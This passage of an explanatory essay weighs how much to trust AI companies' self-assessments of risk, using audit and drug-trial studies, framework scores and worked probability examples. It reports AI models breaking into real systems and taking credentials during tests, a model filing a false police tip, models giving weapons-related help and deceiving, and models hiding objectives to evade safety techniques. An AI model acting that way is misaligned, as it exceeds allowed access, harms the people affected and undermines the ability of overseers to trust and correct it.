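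An agency's focus on risks that fit its mission is weaker evidence of bias than a company's would be, because the law forbids an agency to act outside its powers, while a company is free to study any risk it likes. The Federal Trade Commission might never open a case about biological weapons even if its staff were deeply worried about them, so the lack of cases doesn't show what they believe.

One practical advantage of the division of labor is that consumer and competition regulators can investigate the concentration of power, which companies' safety frameworks leave out, and dependence on chatbots, which the frameworks barely cover. No regulator is similarly placed to address racing between AI developers. Competition regulators exist to stop companies from agreeing to compete less, so an official who follows that mission faithfully will tend to regard such a race as a healthy market.

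## How far to trust a company's assessment of its own risks

Most of what regulators, customers and investors know about a new AI model's dangers comes from the company that sells it. Outsiders rarely have a better measurement to compare the company's assessments with, so it is hard to measure how much its interests distort them. Researchers have found ways to make that comparison for factories that hire their own pollution auditors and for drug companies that pay for trials of their own products.

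### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring factories that could pollute heavily to submit an annual audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards looked good. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Yet factories and auditors admitted that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than it usually cost to take the pollution readings.

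Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether different incentives would produce honest reports. Working with the state regulator, they enrolled all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors. They randomly moved half of the factories to a new system:

1. Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
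2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random sample of the auditor's readings. Auditors knew that the chance of a check was 20 percent.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they presumably attracted less attention. The new system cut false reports by 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

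The size of the effect in Gujarat doesn't carry over to AI, because many auditors there were apparently inventing readings and there is no evidence that AI companies do. But certification and rotation did not keep those auditors honest while the factories they audited chose and paid them, and that finding does apply to AI. An AI company that tests its own model has an even more direct stake in the result than a hired auditor does.

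The new system would be hard to copy in full for AI. The engineers could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. An outside evaluator can repeat a company's test on the same model, but can't measure the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe. The researchers also introduced all four changes together, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing who pays would have been enough. Honest reports probably reduced pollution only because the regulator already punished factories with very high readings.

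### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Drug trials are closer to what AI companies do, because a company's scientists can run a careful trial and still get a flattering answer. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research. It combined 75 papers, most of which compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

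Industry-funded studies were 27 percent more likely than other studies to find that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded ones would. The evidence on side effects is much weaker. It came from only four papers and was compatible with industry-funded studies being much more or much less likely to report favorable findings on harm. This gap matters when applying the review to AI, because a company's risk assessment is about harm.

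The reviewers found no difference between the industry-funded studies and the others in how well they randomized patients or kept track of them. The industry-funded studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results about 17 percent less often. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks for bias miss whatever causes the difference. For AI, this suggests that a company's reported results deserve more trust than its summary of them, and that sound technical methods don't rule out bias.

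*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) tested whether companies simply pay for trials of better drugs. It looked at psychiatric drugs that different funders had compared with the same rivals. According to Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect*, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial. ScienceBlog gives the example of the antidepressant Effexor, which beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of three others. Three trials are too few to prove anything about Effexor, but the initial analysis covered 509 trials.

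Oostrom found that publication bias explains an important part of the difference, since readers get a distorted picture when unfavorable trials go unpublished. Registering trials before they start may help by making it harder for a company to hide unfavorable ones.

### What a system card leaves to the company

A sponsor can influence a drug trial in many ways without falsifying data. University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists the framing of the question, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis, the choice of results to report and the "spin" in the conclusions. An AI company has similar freedom when it writes a system card. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary framework" that "establishes how we identify and evaluate risks", in Anthropic's own introduction to it. Four choices matter most:

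- *Risks.* The company chooses which dangers to test for, and companies' frameworks have left out racing and the concentration of power.
- *Tests.* A model that fails a hacking task in one hour may succeed in ten, or with better software tools. A company that doesn't push the model hard will find less to worry about.
- *Thresholds.* The company decides what score counts as dangerous. If it does so after seeing the results, it can always set the line just above them.
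- *Results.* The company decides which results to publish and whether to call the overall risk "low".

In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6's own actions to be low, though not negligible, despite finding harmful behavior in some tests. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some tests where the model operated a computer, it knowingly gave small amounts of help toward developing chemical weapons. It also seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when testers told it to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly.

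That judgment may be correct, because a model can behave badly in an artificial test and cause little harm in ordinary use. An outsider with access to the model could repeat the tests. The results are also more credible because they embarrassed the company, which could have left them out if it had wanted only to reassure its customers. The word "low" is much harder to check than the results, since it depends on how often such situations arise in practice and how much damage would follow.

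### How specific the frameworks are

A frontier safety framework could work like the registration of a drug trial. If a company states in advance what it will measure and what result would stop a release, it has less room to reinterpret a bad result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses how much twelve companies commit to in their frameworks. It scores each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

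The scores, published in December 2025, ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54 percent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
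| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding and overseeing | 20% | 75% |

Several of the gaps let a company decide what a result means after seeing it. No company scored above 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds rely on words nobody can measure, such as "severe". Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers that aren't already on their lists.

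Few frameworks describe anyone inside the company whose job is to challenge its safety decisions. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75 percent, much higher than the rest. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Other industries already have such roles, so a company can't easily blame their absence on the immaturity of AI science.

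These figures measure written promises, and a company may be more careful than its framework requires or may ignore the framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment, and the benchmark came from an earlier paper whose lead author also worked on this one. The low percentages therefore partly reflect a demanding standard. The gap between 18 and 54 percent is harder to dismiss, because each practice behind the higher figure had already been adopted by some AI company.

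Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since then. The previous version committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic says it abandoned that approach because the overall danger depends on several companies. The explanation is reasonable, but drug companies can't change the plan for a registered trial so easily. If a company can revise a commitment when it becomes inconvenient, the commitment protects outsiders less than its wording suggests.

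### The break-ins and the police tip

Even an unbiased company can misjudge its own tests. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. According to Mills, in one incident a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information.

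In its September assessment, Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In its prospectus, the company told investors that it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Both statements can be true, since a model can be reckless in pursuing a task it was assigned. But an investor who read only the prospectus would probably be more reassured than one who also read the assessment.

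Anthropic's finding that the models hadn't tried to conceal anything applies only to the four incidents, not to a separate case that British government testers reported.

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the unintended actions minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. METR's October 2026 review also found gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents.

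These 2026 disclosures count in Anthropic's favor, because it made the first of them while preparing to sell shares. They were also less convenient than some earlier ones, because they concerned its own models and testing mistakes. In an earlier announcement, recalled by the news site Common Dreams, Anthropic presented itself as the defender, saying it had thwarted a large AI-run cyberattack that it blamed on a group probably backed by the Chinese state.

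A company willing to disclose problems may still fail to notice them. Anthropic could not have disclosed the false tip before someone detected it, and a configuration error can make a test misleading even when everyone is sincere. An outsider therefore has to allow for honest mistakes as well as bias.

### How much a biased assessment should change an outsider's mind

Simple arithmetic shows how to allow for both. Suppose an outsider, before reading a company's assessment, thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of being high-risk. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be high-risk and 800 low-risk.

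A neutral assessor makes mistakes but doesn't deliberately favor either rating. It correctly rates 720 of the 800 low-risk models "low" (90 percent) and wrongly gives the same rating to 40 of the 200 high-risk models (20 percent). Of the 760 models rated "low", 40 are high-risk, so a "low" rating reduces the estimated chance that a model is high-risk from 20 percent to about 5 percent.

A company that plays down danger might rate 97 percent of low-risk models "low" but also 70 percent of high-risk ones. One that exaggerates might rate 97 percent of high-risk models "high" but also half of the low-risk ones. The same calculation gives these results:

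| Assessor | Chance of high risk after a "low" rating | Chance of high risk after a "high" rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 67% |
| Plays down danger | 15% | 71% |
| Exaggerates danger | 1.5% | 33% |

The direction of a company's bias determines which of its ratings to discount. When a company that plays down danger rates a model "low", the chance that the model is high-risk falls only from 20 to 15 percent. A "high" rating from the same company deserves slightly more weight than one from a neutral assessor. If a company exaggerates danger, its "high" rating is the one to discount, and its "low" rating is strong evidence.

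Critics who think AI companies exaggerate danger to sell products should find a reassuring system card very convincing, and critics who think companies hide danger should take the companies' warnings seriously. Someone who dismisses both the warnings and the reassurances has to believe that a company's risk ratings have almost nothing to do with the actual risks.

An outsider who can't tell whether a company plays down or exaggerates its risks can still learn from its rating. If the two seem equally likely, a "low" rating reduces the outsider's estimate of the chance of high risk to 11 percent, and a "high" rating raises it to 37 percent.

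The bias may also differ from one claim to another. A company may have reason to reassure people about its current model and to warn them about future ones. Its "low" rating for the current model and its warning about the next generation would then both deserve some skepticism, though for different reasons. If it instead warned that a model it was already selling was dangerous, that warning would deserve more weight than either claim because it would go against the company's interest.

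All the percentages here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI. The engineers in Gujarat could work out how often auditors reported falsely by remeasuring the pollution. The equivalent for system cards would be to compare many companies' ratings with what later happened. The worst outcomes are too rare to count, and none has happened so far. Less severe failures, such as successful jailbreaks soon after a company said its safeguards were strong, happen often enough to begin the comparison.

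### What companies tell investors

If a prospectus leaves out an important risk, shareholders who lose money may sue. The website The State of AI argues that this legal risk makes Anthropic's prospectus quite different from its earlier talk of extinction, which had little downside for the company and helped it stand out from rivals.

A company risks a lawsuit if it leaves a danger out of its prospectus but faces almost no penalty for listing one that never materializes, so it has an incentive to mention everything. As with an assessor who exaggerates, the presence of a risk is therefore weak evidence that the company is worried about it, while its absence is more informative. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks when they go public.

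This applies only to harms that could cost shareholders money, so Anthropic may have left lost skills out of its prospectus only because its lawyers thought a lawsuit over them unlikely. A prospectus from SpaceX, which makes the chatbot Grok, likewise describes a harm to women in terms of what it could do to the company. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* reports that SpaceX mentioned Grok's ability to create "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" because it might damage the company's reputation or drive away users and advertisers.

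Outsiders can compare Anthropic's public prospectus with the company's system cards. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, states that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Investors can sue over a false statement, but no government official has vouched for the risk assessment.

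OpenAI's prospectus is not available for comparison. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company filed for its IPO confidentially, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it has since delayed the share sale.

Some of Anthropic's disclosures are more specific than a general warning about extinction. The company told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes its warning that misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. Anthropic also wrote that models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result." Mills adds a warning that the models' capabilities may advance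 faster than the company can develop and check safety measures.

Anthropic's admissions that its ways of measuring alignment may be getting worse give readers a reason to discount the reassurances in its future system cards, whatever they think of its motives. If its measurements do get worse, Anthropic will miss more high-risk models even if its incentives don't change. In the worked example, if a neutral assessor missed 40 percent of high-risk models instead of 20 percent, a model rated "low" would have a 10 percent chance of being high-risk.

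The warnings in the prospectus may not have reduced demand for Anthropic's shares much, though. The company raised $81.3 billion, a record, and its shares rose on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors may have bought despite the warnings rather than because of them, or skipped the section, which ran to more than 90 pages. Either way, a statement that didn't noticeably reduce demand is weaker evidence of candor than one that drove buyers away.

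### Outside testers and who pays them

The most obvious remedy is to have someone else test the model. In the worked example, when a company that plays down danger rates its model "low", there is still a 15 percent chance that the risk is high. That chance falls to 4 percent if a neutral outside tester agrees with the rating and rises to 59 percent if the tester disagrees.

If the outside tester plays down danger as much as the company does, a second "low" rating reduces the chance only to 12 percent. Both calculations also assume that the tester's mistakes are independent of the company's. But a tester who runs the company's own tests, with the time and access the company allows, will tend to miss whatever the company missed, so a second opinion adds little even if the tester is completely honest.

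How testers are paid influences which kind of tester a company gets. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Experience in Gujarat suggests that this condition isn't enough. Factories there could replace an auditor whose report they disliked, so auditors had a reason to write clean reports even without a bonus. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar problem among credit rating agencies. One study compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

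In a version of the Gujarat system for AI, developers might pay into a common fund, and a regulator would randomly assign a qualified tester to each model. A second team would repeat some of the tests without warning, and testers whose results it couldn't reproduce would lose pay or future work. Amodei's November proposal to license evaluators would supply the testers, but not the random assignment or the repeated tests.

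One difficulty in applying Gujarat's example to AI is that only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and few outsiders can test them well, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could measure the same pollutants. Some qualified testers have worked for the developers or hope to. A government institute doesn't need the companies' money because taxpayers fund it, but the British one depends on companies for early access to models.

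Insurers are another possible check, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how they can inspect a customer's safety practices, charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. Insurers have also failed to limit risk, for example by charging too little to win business or by encouraging customers to hide information. The article therefore proposes that governments require coverage for catastrophic accidents, ideally from a specialized insurer owned jointly by the main developers, and forbid companies to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

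The author's employer insures AI and would probably benefit from growing demand for such insurance, although it did not fund the research. The larger problem is that insurers may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers therefore face the same insolvency problem as developers, so insurance is more promising for accidents on the scale of a serious cyberattack.

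A company can also give power to people inside it who don't profit from its sales. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. This removes one source of bias in choosing the board. However, Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it serves good corporate governance more than AI safety. The trustees would still depend largely on the company's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

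### Legal duties and whistleblowers

Laws in California and the European Union now turn some voluntary promises into duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which must also cover models used only inside the company. In the European Union, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

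Fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones. As Stelling and colleagues explain, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company could break a promise to pause development when a model reaches a particular score, but it could almost never break a promise to "consider" pausing "as appropriate". The European approach is better in this respect because the company doesn't choose all the criteria, although officials still have to judge whether a vague framework meets them.

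The fine is also small for the largest developers. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity or a lawsuit that cited the violation would probably cost the company more than the fine.

Neither law requires anything like the "Public Risk Statement" that Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish about harms to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance profit with a public purpose, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti says its disclosures so far describe effort more than results. The new statement would have to report who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Those are useful questions, but a company that answered them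 without an outside check would have as much freedom as it has in writing a system card.

Employees can sometimes correct a company's account of its own risks. SB 53 protects safety staff at large developers from retaliation if they report a serious danger of catastrophe, which is an improvement on the silence OpenAI imposed on departing employees until 2024. This protection helps most against deliberate messaging, when employees know that a public statement is misleading or that the company has withheld a bad result. It helps much less against motivated reasoning or an organizational frame, because employees who share the company's mistaken view won't see a problem to report.

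Whistleblowing also accomplishes little unless someone can act on what it reveals. Before the experiment in Gujarat began, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The regulator barely reviewed the reports it received, and the factories had gone to court to get rid of the audits. Although everybody knew about the problem, the reports became more honest only when the auditors no longer depended on the factories for work and could expect someone to check their readings.
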